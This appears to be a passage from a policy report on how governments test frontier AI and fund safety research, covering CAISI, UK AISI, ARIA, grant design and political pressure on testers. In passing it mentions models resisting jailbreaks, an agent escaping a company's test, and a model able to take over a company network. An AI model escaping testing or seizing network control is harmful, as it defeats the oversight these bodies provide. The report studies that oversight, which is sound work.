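### Evaluating Chinese models

The American centre has tested several open-weight Chinese models. In an early evaluation, the centre, then called CAISI, found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. It warned that their security weaknesses and censorship could pose risks to developers, consumers and national security.

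CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found that it was about eight months behind the frontier. It was the most capable Chinese model the centre had assessed, and it did best in mathematics, software engineering and natural science, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

The evaluators estimate the lag in months by combining scores on many benchmarks and plotting each country's best public models by release date. The lag is roughly the time since American models reached the Chinese model's level. This figure is easy to remember, but it depends on how fast American models improve. If they gain two points a month, a Chinese model 16 points behind is eight months behind. If they speed up to four points a month, the same 16-point gap will eventually equal only four months, even though the Chinese model is no closer.

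Results on safeguards are harder to summarise. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, would help an agent develop software attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. But it seemed to resist jailbreaks and hijacking attempts better than other Chinese open-weight models. Users who run such a model themselves can get round its safeguards anyway, so this matters more to a company choosing a chatbot than to a security agency.

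There are good reasons to read these evaluations critically, besides the centre's job of promoting American AI. They cover cost and adoption, which are commercial matters that have little to do with danger. The centre compares public models, so the lag it measures leaves out whatever companies on either side have not released. A single figure for overall ability can also hide a much smaller gap in the one skill that worries officials.

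AISI has no duty to help American companies, so its results are a useful check on the American centre's. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. In July the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and found that it too trailed the leading American closed models on cyber tasks. The evidence for a lag therefore doesn't come only from the American centre, though the size of the lag depends on what testers measure.

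The lag is most useful to security officials as warning time. If AISI's estimate holds, an open-weight model would match a closed model from April between August and November. Nobody can recall an open-weight model or force its users to keep the safeguards on, so defenders should finish their most urgent patching before then. If the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, models that are four to seven months behind can complete tasks about a third to just over half as long as the leading models can.

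The figure is harder to use for deciding export policy. A lag of eight months might show that chip controls are working, or that they have failed to stop a rival from staying close. To tell which, officials would need an estimate of what the lag would have been without controls, and no model test can provide that. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, so outsiders have less to check.

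### Does the body work?

Output is the easiest thing to count. AISI listed about 40 posts on its website between February and late October 2026, including the Mythos evaluation and several partnership announcements. A simple count would give each of these the same weight, so a body with a publication target will publish more small things.

| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
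| Reports and evaluations | That staff are working | Rewards quantity |
| Decisions changed | That findings matter to officials | Officials may credit the body for what they would have done anyway |
| Flaws fixed before release | That companies respond | A fix may stop only the attack that testers demonstrated |
| Warnings that proved right | That the body's judgement is sound | Vague warnings can't fail, and a heeded warning may look wrong |

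The body can tell whether a briefing changed an official's decision only if it knows what she intended beforehand. The policy lead can ask her to write this down, then compare it with what she does. If she planned to approve a chatbot for her department but rejects it after seeing the test, the body has evidence that the test affected her decision. If she already planned to reject it, the test gave her some confidence in that decision, which is less valuable.

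The government has already described one decision that an outsider could trace this way. In the written statement *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) reported that the organisations affected by the summer's AI incidents had all met the cyber security standards in their jurisdictions. Ministers are considering whether Britain's Cyber Assessment Framework, a forthcoming code of practice or NCSC guidance needs stronger protections for autonomous AI, and AISI is to supply evidence. When the new texts appear, anyone can compare them with the old ones and ask which changes came from AISI.

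The body should record how many flaws it reported, how many the company fixed before release, and how many of those fixes withstood a new attack. If testers reported 20 flaws and the company fixed 15, but only 12 fixes held, the success rate is 60% rather than 75%. An auditor could see these numbers in confidence if publishing them would help attackers. The auditor should also check how serious the flaws were, because a company could fix 19 trivial flaws and leave the one serious flaw unfixed.

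Scoring warnings is simple if the body gives each one a date and a probability:

score = (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast's probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% warning scores 0.09 if it comes true and 0.49 if it doesn't. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25, so a body that can't beat that adds little. AISI's published doubling time was right about the direction of change but underestimated its speed, since progress exceeded the estimate twice within months. Warnings like the November letter, which gave no probability or date, can't be scored.

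There is little public evidence that these bodies have an effect, though there is strong evidence that their findings reach the top of government, at least in Britain. Narayan gave Parliament the five-month doubling figure in September, and the prime minister read AISI's letter aloud. But there is no public record in any of the three cases of a company delaying, changing or withdrawing a model because government testers found a problem, though this may have happened in private. Most claims about effects come from ministers or the institutes, who benefit if people believe them.

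A national audit office could learn more, because it can read confidential reports and interview officials. Parliament can also ask questions, if the body makes itself available to answer them. In a September letter published by UK Parliament, a Commons committee complained that it had asked AISI for a meeting in July and waited almost two months without confirmation. AISI then offered a date when members would be away. It had an incident to deal with that summer, but a body that wants more power or money needs to be more responsive to legislators.

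### The readiness assessment

In November 2026, the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*. It includes an assessment, led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), of how ready 24 countries are to deal with the risks of advanced AI. The assessment covers six dimensions and 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August.

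Most countries did relatively well on institutions and organisation. They were weaker on technical safety and evaluation, on verification and compliance, and on accountability and the governance of the wider AI industry. Fewer than 30% of the countries (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The same was true of arrangements for limiting what deployed AI systems have permission to do.

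The pattern is plausible, because a government can announce an institute much faster than it can build a reliable test. But the assessment covers countries rather than individual bodies, and it measures preparations rather than results. A government could do well in it because of a reporting rule that companies ignore, or badly because its good arrangements are secret. Qiao and colleagues warn against using the assessment as a ranking. A funder will get more from using the indicators as a checklist, for example to ask whether a country has ever rehearsed its response to an AI emergency.

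### Testing without power

Critics argue that a tester who can't stop a release falsely reassures the public, because people who hear that a government institute examines new models assume it would block a dangerous one. In September ARI (2026) and other campaign groups wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary agreements cover only what companies allow. They asked for mandatory independent audits and for safety standards that the government sets and enforces.

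British politicians have made similar complaints. Westminster Brief reports that one MP asked whether voluntary commitments through AISI were still enough, and that the minister replied that Britain already regulates AI at the point of use and has taken new powers over chatbots. That reply is weak because rules on use do little about an agent that escapes from a company's test before anyone has bought it, and they can't make a company show its model to AISI. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised this with Burnham in the Commons.

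AISI's most prominent findings this year have been worrying. It reported that a model could take over a company network, and it told the prime minister that AI might outpace human control. A regulator would need tests like AISI's before it could justify stopping a release. Without them, it would have to rely on the companies' own evidence or act on suspicion.

But this answers only the criticism that testing gives false comfort. Ministers still have no legal power to halt a release after AISI warns them. A government that keeps this arrangement should disclose that limit whenever it advertises its testing. It should also record every case in which a company went ahead despite an unresolved warning. A list of such cases would be the strongest argument for giving someone the power to stop a release, and several years without one would be a fair argument for waiting.

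## Paying for research outside government

A testing body can employ only a fraction of the people whose work it needs. It can support the others through grants, contracts, free computing, a research agency or a new laboratory.

### When to pay someone else

Outside funding makes the most sense for open scientific questions. For example, nobody yet knows how to make sure that a much more capable AI does what people intend, so a government can't tell which skills to hire for. It does better to fund several approaches at once and expect most of them to fail.

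Governments also fund outside research to get rare expertise. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study how rules and incentives shape behaviour. They and their colleagues are applying that work to the control of AI with a British grant, according to *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* from the AI Security Institute (AISI). Neither is likely to give up a professorship for a civil service post, and AISI needs them for only one question.

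Some work also needs to be independent of government. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* includes a project on the risks of using AI in local government decisions. Few people would trust a ministry's report that councils were using AI safely. A university is more credible, provided the funder can't veto what it publishes.

A government should hire its own researchers when the work requires access to unreleased models or secret material, or when it needs an answer within weeks. It also needs some technical staff before it funds outside research, so that it can judge proposals on their quality rather than on how fashionable they are.

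### Research grants

AISI's first scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, pays for research on how society can withstand failures and misuse of AI. Ministers announced £8.5 million for it in May 2024, including £4 million for a first phase of about 20 projects, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. More than 300 teams applied, and over 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82. An expert panel then assessed those, and AISI awarded 20 of them grants of up to £200,000. The projects were due to produce findings within 12 months, so a funder can now ask AISI for the final reports.

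The Challenge Fund followed in March 2025 with £5 million for projects on misuse, human oversight and the protection of critical systems. At £50,000 to £200,000 each, that is enough for 25 to 100 projects. The UK government promised in *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* to announce the winners within 12 weeks. But the call stayed open until August, and the notice on Contracts Finder (2025) gives a start date of 1 April 2026, almost 13 months after the launch. The notice lists the same day as the end date, so the date may be a placeholder.

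AISI's largest scheme is the Alignment Project, which began in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and charities. New partners later raised the total to £27 million. More than 800 teams applied. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with awards ranging from £50,000 to £1 million and averaging £450,000.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) selects proposals in two stages, according to *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. Applicants first submit a short form, which AISI judges on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. Each shortlisted team then works for four weeks with a "research sponsor" who helps improve the proposal. A panel that excludes the sponsor assesses the revised proposal.

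Giving each applicant a sponsor improves the proposals but takes scarce staff time. If a sponsor spent one day a week on each of the 101 teams, the four weeks would take 404 working days, nearly two years of one person's time. Cavanaugh and Camilleri had this kind of burden in mind when they advised AISI not to become a research funder.

AISI planned to decide within 14 to 16 weeks of opening the call. It announced the winners after 29 weeks, though some may have heard earlier. Grantees then had up to two weeks to sign and about two more to start, and AISI pays monthly in arrears. A team that first heard in the public announcement would therefore have received its first payment almost nine months after the call opened.

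A team that is paid in arrears and spends £1 million over a year has to cover about £83,000 for the first month, and the same again if the payment takes another month to arrive. A university can manage that, but a new non-profit may not be able to. AISI will consider one advance payment in exceptional cases. A funder that wants small organisations to apply should offer that advance routinely.

Charities can fund research faster than governments can. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for about $10 million of policy work, asks for an initial application that takes under an hour and promises a final decision within eight weeks. Governments have to be more careful about fairness and fraud, but they could still use a short initial application.

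Funders may also be tempted to review applications less carefully when a call draws many of them. AISI's first-stage form allows up to 1,200 words for the problem, the timetable and the budget, so 800 applications could contain nearly a million words, and AISI had given itself a week to assess them. In another publicly funded British call, for cybersecurity research, AI rejected half of the applications before any person had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). A funder that sorts applications this way should have people read a random sample of the rejects. If three out of 50 sampled rejects deserved shortlisting, a total of 400 rejects would probably include about 24 good proposals.

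Advisers can have conflicts of interest too. Yoshua Bengio is one of the experts who guide the Alignment Project's research focus, and LawZero, the non-profit he founded, received one of the project's grants. The field is so small that excluding every adviser's organisation would rule out some of the best applicants, so the funder should instead publish who recused themselves from which decisions.

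The winning projects are less than a year old, so it is too early to judge their science. When AISI announced the winners in February 2026, it said a second round would open in the summer. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although AISI expects to offer other academic grants. Some of the alignment team had left with Irving for Resolution, which may be part of the reason. When a funder drops a promised round, researchers who planned their hiring around it lose months.

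### A research agency

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) pays for long, risky programmes and gives each director a lot of freedom to change course. Its Safeguarded AI programme develops ways to prove mathematically that software and AI-controlled machinery will behave as specified. It has £59 million, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*, and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. That is about £17 million a year, a quarter of AISI's £66 million.

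ARIA cancelled its largest planned award shortly before the deadline of 1 October 2025. It had planned to choose the recipient in two phases (ARIA, 2025). Up to five teams would share £1 million to prepare proposals, and then one non-profit would receive £18 million to develop AI systems that could use the programme's tools.

David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, gave the reasons in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought ordinary commercial progress would soon supply many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to buy, and that, more likely than not, ARIA would have picked no winner. Ammann reports in the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the money went to the mathematical tools instead.

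ARIA spent at most £1 million on first-phase grants for the abandoned competition, about 6% of the £18 million award it avoided, and everyone who had been writing a proposal lost that time. A conventional grant committee might well have gone ahead because the call was already out. But a handful of people made the decision after a few conversations, and they relied on a forecast. By the end of 2027, anyone can check that forecast by seeing whether general-purpose models do what the funded team was supposed to make possible.

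The programme has produced more theory and software than finished applications. Several of its theory projects have closed, and in May 2026 Ammann still had money to allocate for applications, with cybersecurity first. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a firewall whose software has been mathematically proven correct. If a water company or power grid operator installs one, that will be better evidence of success than papers.

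ARIA's second programme, Scaling Trust, has nearly £50 million for research on how AI agents can deal securely with one another. ARIA accepts applications continuously and makes awards every quarter, so teams don't have to wait for an annual call.

### Computing for academics

Academics often have the ideas and students for AI research but can't afford the chips. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives them computing, data and models instead of cash. Its pilot began in 2024 and has supported more than 800 projects, with contributions from over 25 companies and non-profits, according to *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* (Jamison, 2026).

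On 1 September 2026 the National Science Foundation announced an operations centre to turn the pilot into permanent infrastructure. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will run it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. They will manage the suppliers, operate a single national portal, train users and collect their feedback. Training matters because researchers can't benefit from a free allocation if they can't get their code to run on an unfamiliar machine.

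At the assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, an allocation of 10,000 chip-hours is worth $30,000, and 800 of them would cost $24 million. One allocation is plenty for testing small open-weight models but far too little for the training study described earlier, which would use up the allocations of 17 projects to train twenty versions of a 10-billion-parameter model. The people running a public resource therefore have to choose between helping many researchers a little and making a few expensive studies possible.

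NAIRR serves AI research in general, and the count of 800 projects measures its use rather than any gain in AI safety. A government that wants safety research from such a resource should reserve a share of its computing capacity for that work and count the results separately.

Companies also donate computing power. Nvidia has pledged $250 million worth over five years for British AI safety research, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). If Nvidia values the donation at $3 per chip-hour, $50 million a year would keep about 1,900 chips running constantly. At $6 per chip-hour, it would keep only half as many running, so a government should ask for pledges in chip-hours of a named type of chip.

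### Paying for a test

A government that knows which test it wants can ask a specialist firm to build it. The American centre worked with Scale AI, which builds evaluations for public and private customers, on a chemistry benchmark called DualChem. Scale had approached the centre, and the government chose the subject. They announced the partnership in February 2025, and Scale published the benchmark 20 months later, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

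DualChem has 600 questions that could serve either a good or a harmful purpose, such as how to carry out a particular synthesis. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which typically answered half of the questions correctly; the best scored about 67%. Models usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

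The result on refusals is more useful to officials because it points to something developers can fix. The accuracy score measures how well models answer chemistry questions, but a novice with a correct answer still has to make it work in a laboratory. Measuring how much a model helps would take a trial comparing novices who have the model with novices who don't.

The partnership was a cooperative research and development agreement, under which an American agency can contribute staff and facilities but can't pay its partner. That suits a centre with a budget of $10 million a year, but it also lets the partner work at its own pace, and 20 months is a long time when models improve every few months.

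A government can estimate the price of commissioning a similar test. Suppose each question takes five hours to write and two hours to check, at $100 an hour. Then 600 questions would cost $420,000. Testing thirty models would produce 18,000 answers, and having experts spend ten minutes marking each one would add $300,000 at the same rate. Computing would cost very little in comparison, so the buyer should first ask who will do the marking.

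Scale's policy chief, Max Fenkell, stressed that the questions must be new to the models. A contract should therefore give the government the full set of them, forbid the firm from using it for other customers, and hold back part of the fee until an independent chemist has re-marked a sample.

### A new laboratory

Founding a laboratory is the slowest and most expensive option, and it makes sense only when no existing organisation has the right mix of skills. Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab will combine AI engineers with biologists. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) gives it the initial jobs of detecting new biological threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments. According to HM Treasury, the lab's £100 million of public money is part of a £165 million biosecurity initiative, and the rest goes to surveillance and medical countermeasures.

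OpenAI has promised £100 million of in-kind support, and Anthropic has promised up to £100 million. Google DeepMind and the London firm Basecamp Research will also collaborate, but no sum has been stated for either.

If the public money must last five years, the lab can spend £20 million a year. At IFP's cost per post, roughly £260,000, that would pay for 77 people and leave nothing for equipment. Over the same period, the companies' £200 million would provide £40 million in credits a year, or about £520,000 per person, twice the cost of each post. Some projects could use that much, but a lab with more credits than its staff need may run unnecessary work to use them up. If credits expire unused, the companies have given less than they promised, so ministers should report the amount researchers spent.

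Ministers announced the lab only on 24 October 2026, so it is too early for results. Until it has staff and a building, the best measures of its progress are when it hires a director, how many scientists it employs, and when a health agency first uses one of its tools. These measures do not show whether the companies' contributions compromise its independence.

### Dividing £15 million

A funder with £15 million, the Alignment Project's original funding, has to decide how many projects to back. The table uses assumed costs of £20,000 for choosing and supervising each grant, or a little over three weeks of a staff member's time, and £130,000 a year for a university researcher, including overheads.

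| Split | Grants | Paid to researchers | Cost of running the grants | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1 million each | 14 | £14.0 million | £0.28 million | 108 |
| 8 of £1 million and 31 of £200,000 | 39 | £14.2 million | £0.78 million | 109 |
| £200,000 each | 68 | £13.6 million | £1.36 million | 105 |
| £50,000 each | 214 | £10.7 million | £4.28 million | 82 |
| 40 of £100,000, then £1 million more for the best 10 | 50 | £14.0 million | £1.0 million | 108 |

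The smallest grants are a poor use of the money, because running them takes over a quarter of the fund and each one buys less than five months of work. The total amount of research hardly changes between grant sizes of £200,000 and £1 million, but larger grants let people attempt different work. A £1 million grant lets four researchers work together for nearly two years, long enough to build something and find out why it fails. A £200,000 grant pays one person for 18 months, which suits a mathematical question or a first experiment.

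Suppose each large project has a 10% chance of an important result. Fourteen of them then have a 77% chance of producing at least one:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

where *p* is each project's chance and *n* the number of projects. For 68 small projects to do as well, each would need a chance of about 2.1%. So small grants win if a fifth of the money preserves more than about a fifth of the chance. That is plausible for theory, and implausible for work that needs a team and a lot of computing.

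The last row resembles ARIA's two-phase design. If one idea in ten would succeed with full funding, 40 starting projects contain four good ones on average, while 14 large grants contain 1.4. Picking ten of the 40 at random would keep one of the four, or 25%. The staged plan therefore does better than the large grants if the funder can use the first year's work to keep more than 35% of the good ideas. A technical body with competent staff ought to manage that, so staging is probably the best default. However, it delays full funding, so the strongest teams spend a year on a small budget and may take another offer.

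### Would it have happened anyway?

Public money can displace private money. A charity that planned to support a project may spend its money elsewhere once the government pays, and a company may cut its own research. The Alignment Project's growth is some evidence against this, since the fund began with £15 million and later gained another £12 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. But one of the new partners was the Australian government, and a charity that contributed might otherwise have funded the same researchers directly, so it is unclear how much new research resulted.

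Both AISI and ARIA ask whether work would happen without their support. The Challenge Fund gave priority to projects that would not go ahead otherwise, though applicants have an incentive to say this about their own. ARIA's cancelled award is more convincing because the agency concluded that the work would happen anyway and gave up a project it had already advertised.

A funder can estimate displacement by checking how many of the projects it nearly funded went ahead anyway. The Alignment Project turned down 41 shortlisted teams. If 16 of them went ahead without its money, about 39% of the winners would probably have done so too, and only about £16 million of the £27 million paid for research that would not otherwise exist. This method somewhat understates displacement, because rejected proposals are likely to be weaker and find it harder to attract other money. But it requires little more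 than phoning the 41 teams a year after the decision.

A related complaint is that taxpayers are funding work that developers should pay for themselves, since developers profit from models that behave reliably. Developers do fund some outside research. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, lists 11 grants worth more than $5 million, and OpenAI provides about 21% of the Alignment Project's funding.

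The complaint that AI companies should pay for this research themselves is right when the research mainly fixes one company's product. It is weaker for general methods, such as a proof or a test that everyone can use, because no single company can keep the benefit and each would rather let a rival pay. Before each award, a funder can ask which developers would buy the result if it were not free. If only one would, that developer should pay. If all of them would, the government should seek cash contributions from them and insist on open publication.

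### Does it speed up AI?

Some safety research also makes AI more capable. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford have an Alignment Project grant for a training method whose results are easier to predict. They will also test whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, developers may adopt the change for its speed and never use the part of the work meant to make models safer.

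ARIA acknowledges a similar effect. Dalrymple said that the agency would release its tools publicly, and that leading AI companies could use them to train models in formal reasoning. He called this a "win-win" because models that are better at proofs would make the tools more useful. That could well be true for protecting a power grid, but a model that reasons better about code is also better at finding security flaws in it.

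No one has measured the net effect of any of these programmes well. The sums are tiny compared with what the companies spend on development, so they are unlikely to speed it up much, though a single good idea can be worth far more than the grant that paid for it. Refusing every project that might improve capabilities would go too far, because most methods for controlling a model also make it more useful.

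A funder can ask one reviewer, separate from those judging the science, whether a developer would adopt the result if it had no safety benefit. If the reviewer says yes, the grant should pay for the safety experiment first, and the researchers should agree before they start on who will see the results before publication. Two years later, the funder should find out which developers use the work and for what. If they use it to train models faster but ignore the safety method, the funder should give the next application of that kind the lowest priority.

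## Protecting findings from political and company pressure

Political and company pressure can undermine a testing body's independence even if nobody falsifies a result. A minister can leave the director's post empty or delay a report until it is out of date. A company can hint that it will deliver its next model late for testing, or offer the lead tester a job. In 2026 the American centre lost two directors and, according to press reports, some of its freedom to publish. Much of this account comes from unnamed officials, so it should be treated with caution.

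### The American centre's year

Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, started as the centre's director on Monday 20 April and was out by Thursday. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) relays a Washington Post report in which unnamed people said the White House had removed him. Officials reportedly disliked that he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a public fight with the administration. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder account, also from unnamed sources, in which Burns was still being onboarded when the Commerce Department chose someone else. The department's on-record statement covers only its choice of Chris Fall as "the next Director".

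In May the department took down without explanation a section of its website about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the president's new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. The Journal's unnamed sources said Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials behind the instruction, and linked it to fears that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman, replying on the record, spoke only of "a whole-of-government effort".

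Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June, asking them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". His office released the letter four days later in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Budd wrote well before August, the month to which ABC News dates Congress's questions.

Fall resigned on 20 July, after less than three months in the job. The Commerce Department confirmed this to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) and named Arvind Raman as acting director. Raman was already running NIST full-time, having been sworn in on 30 June, according to NIST (2026). An unnamed official told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary, although nothing in the department's April statement, as Mitchell quotes it, suggested that. The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but had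 not done so sixteen weeks later.

On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the commerce secretary to justify all of this. Khanna (2026) cites public reporting that the White House ousted both Burns and Fall, but the department has confirmed only that Fall resigned.

ABC News reported on 8 November that, according to two former officials, the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both officials spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

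Fall's appointment, his resignation and Raman's acting role are therefore well documented, but the order to stop publishing, the new reporting line and the reasons for Burns's removal are not. Budd's and Khanna's letters both cite the Journal's story, so they don't independently confirm the order to stop publishing.

### What the centre still publishes

The centre has published some work since the reported order, so ABC News' statement that it has stopped publishing its research is too broad. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) came out on 17 July, five weeks after the order, and its *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed on 23 July. The centre's news list on the NIST website also includes an item on GLM-5.3, a third Chinese model; guidance on responding to incidents; and a draft guide to measuring how much AI adds to what people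 can do.

The list's most recent report on an American model is a joint test with Britain from the Biden years, so the June order can't by itself explain why there are no newer ones. The centre had completed at least 40 evaluations by May, but the list includes only a handful of them.

The centre's reports on Chinese models may also have become narrower. Khanna cites press coverage saying that the centre no longer publishes its findings on propaganda and censorship in these models. The summary of the GLM-5.2 assessment is consistent with that claim, since it covers abilities, safeguards and security but not censorship, which the centre examined in DeepSeek's models in 2025. The administration's own AI Action Plan tells the centre to publish such findings, though only "as appropriate".

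### Two readings of the move towards the White House

Critics fear that officials will alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) explains why they think the industry has enough influence to make this happen. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his job as White House AI adviser in March, reportedly opposed the June order until officials shortened the early-access period. Later that month, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, apparently after a tip from another company. If companies can influence decisions like these, they have good reason to try to influence test results too.

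Some of the president's allies want to protect the centre, as does the Brennan Center, a frequent critic of the administration. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) asked Congress in March to guard the centre's work against political turnover and to increase its funding.

On a more hopeful reading, testers who report to the White House might at least be present when decisions are made. The centre had little influence inside NIST. Transformer reports that it seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government took the model offline, but its results apparently had little effect on what happened. Cabinet members and people close to the president fought over the decision among themselves. ABC News also notes that some people expect the centre to get more money.

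Britain's experience offers some support for this view. AISI has grown closer to Prime Minister Burnham, who read its warning to MPs and whose government promised it more money. It still publishes, and this year it released a report on a serious failure in its own testing. But the warning suited Burnham's plans. A finding that embarrassed the government or a company it favours would be a harder test of AISI's independence.

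American ministers have so far been keenest to promote the results they welcome. When the centre published its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, the commerce secretary announced, according to NIST, that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". Ministers can give the public a slanted version of the results without changing any scores. A simple remedy is for the testers to write the summary and for ministers to comment in a separate statement.

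Both readings could be right, because the centre could gain money and influence while telling the public less. A legislature should therefore check them separately. To judge influence, it can look at the final 2027 budget, the appointment of a permanent director, and whether officials use the centre's tests when they restrict or approve a model. To check for muting, it can request the testers' draft of each report and compare it with the published text. An unflattering public report on a leading American model would considerably weaken the critics' case. If the budget triples and the public reports still cover only Chinese models, the critics will have been right about the muting, which is the part that affects the public.

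### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress has lost an expert body before, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created by law in 1972 to explain the consequences of new technology to its members. By 1995 the office had about 140 staff and cost about $22 million a year, roughly 1% of what Congress spent on itself. It had produced about 750 reports and papers on subjects including nuclear weapons, lie detectors and health care.

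To protect its independence, the founders of the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment gave it a governing board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, which appointed the director for a six-year term. This seems to have protected the findings. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter concluded in a paper for the office that a perfect or near-perfect defence against Soviet missiles was too remote a prospect to base policy on. The Pentagon wanted the paper withdrawn, but the office had outside experts review it and stood by it.

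The board and the fixed term did not protect the office's budget. Republicans won both houses in November 1994 on a promise to shrink government, and Congress's own agencies were an obvious place to start cutting. Opponents of the office complained that its reports often took more than a year, too long to influence a bill, and that universities or other agencies could do the work. Some conservatives still resented its papers on missile defence. A few Republicans, notably Representative Amo Houghton, fought to save the office, but Congress ended its funding and it closed on 29 September 1995. Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so the office still has a legal basis but no staff.

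The replacement was slow and partial. Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), began a small trial of technology assessment in 2002 but set up a dedicated science and technology team only in 2019, long after the original office's staff had left. An attempt that year to revive the original office with $6 million failed.

The American centre is more exposed to political pressure than the office was. It is not established by law, has no bipartisan board, and has less than half the office's budget, even before adjusting for inflation. The office's closure also shows the risk of relying on a narrow group of users. It worked mainly for committee leaders, and the 1994 election replaced them with people who had relied on it less. A testing body should brief the opposition and new members as routinely as it briefs ministers, because they will eventually vote on its budget.

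### Company influence

Developers can influence a testing body without asking for anything. A tester who still owns shares in a company, or hopes to work there, has a reason to judge its models leniently. The testing body as a whole has the same incentive if it relies on voluntary access or donated computing credits, since the company can withdraw either without giving a reason.

The dispute over ARIA, a British research agency, shows how hard it is to manage conflicts of interest among an agency's leaders. Matt Clifford, ARIA's chair and a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a senior role at Anthropic in 2026 and intended to keep his public post. In a September letter published by the House of Commons, Chi Onwurah, who chairs its science committee, described the new job as global lobbying and called the conflict of interest clear. She asked what assessment the government had made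 before agreeing to the arrangement, and how it would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic.

The defence of such an arrangement would be recusal, meaning that the chair leaves the room when the board discusses anything that affects his other employer. Recusal works for a single grant but works badly for a research agency's chair, because much of what ARIA funds involves AI and a discussion of strategy has no obvious point at which to leave. The chair would also learn which ideas the agency considers promising, even if he never voted on one. The letter contains no suggestion that Clifford has misused anything, but outsiders couldn't tell if someone in his position did.

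Onwurah also asked whether a conflict of interest can be too large for recusal. A workable rule would be to check the past year's agendas. If the person would have had to recuse themselves from more than a quarter of the business, they should choose between the jobs.

The argument for accepting some conflicts of interest is that the expertise exists mainly in the companies, since hardly anyone has trained a frontier model anywhere else. Paul Christiano, head of AI safety at the American centre, previously led work on aligning models at OpenAI, according to Transformer. A body that refused to hire such people would be easier for a developer to fool, because former insiders know where problems tend to go unnoticed and which explanations to doubt.

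Managers are easier to find elsewhere. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and then spent three years at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded laboratory that could compete with industry for staff while remaining independent of commercial interests. That would help with pay, but the laboratory's researchers would still come from the same few companies, and it would depend on the Commerce Department for its work.

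Governments should therefore manage conflicts of interest rather than try to hire people who have none. New staff should sell their shares in AI developers. American law already makes this easier by letting officials postpone capital gains tax on shares they must sell for ethics reasons. Staff should not work on their former employer's models for a year, and should tell the director as soon as they begin talking to a developer about a job.

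Under these rules, if four of the six people on a cyber team came from the same developer, only two could test its models during the first year. A director should therefore recruit from several companies and universities, even if one company has the strongest candidates.

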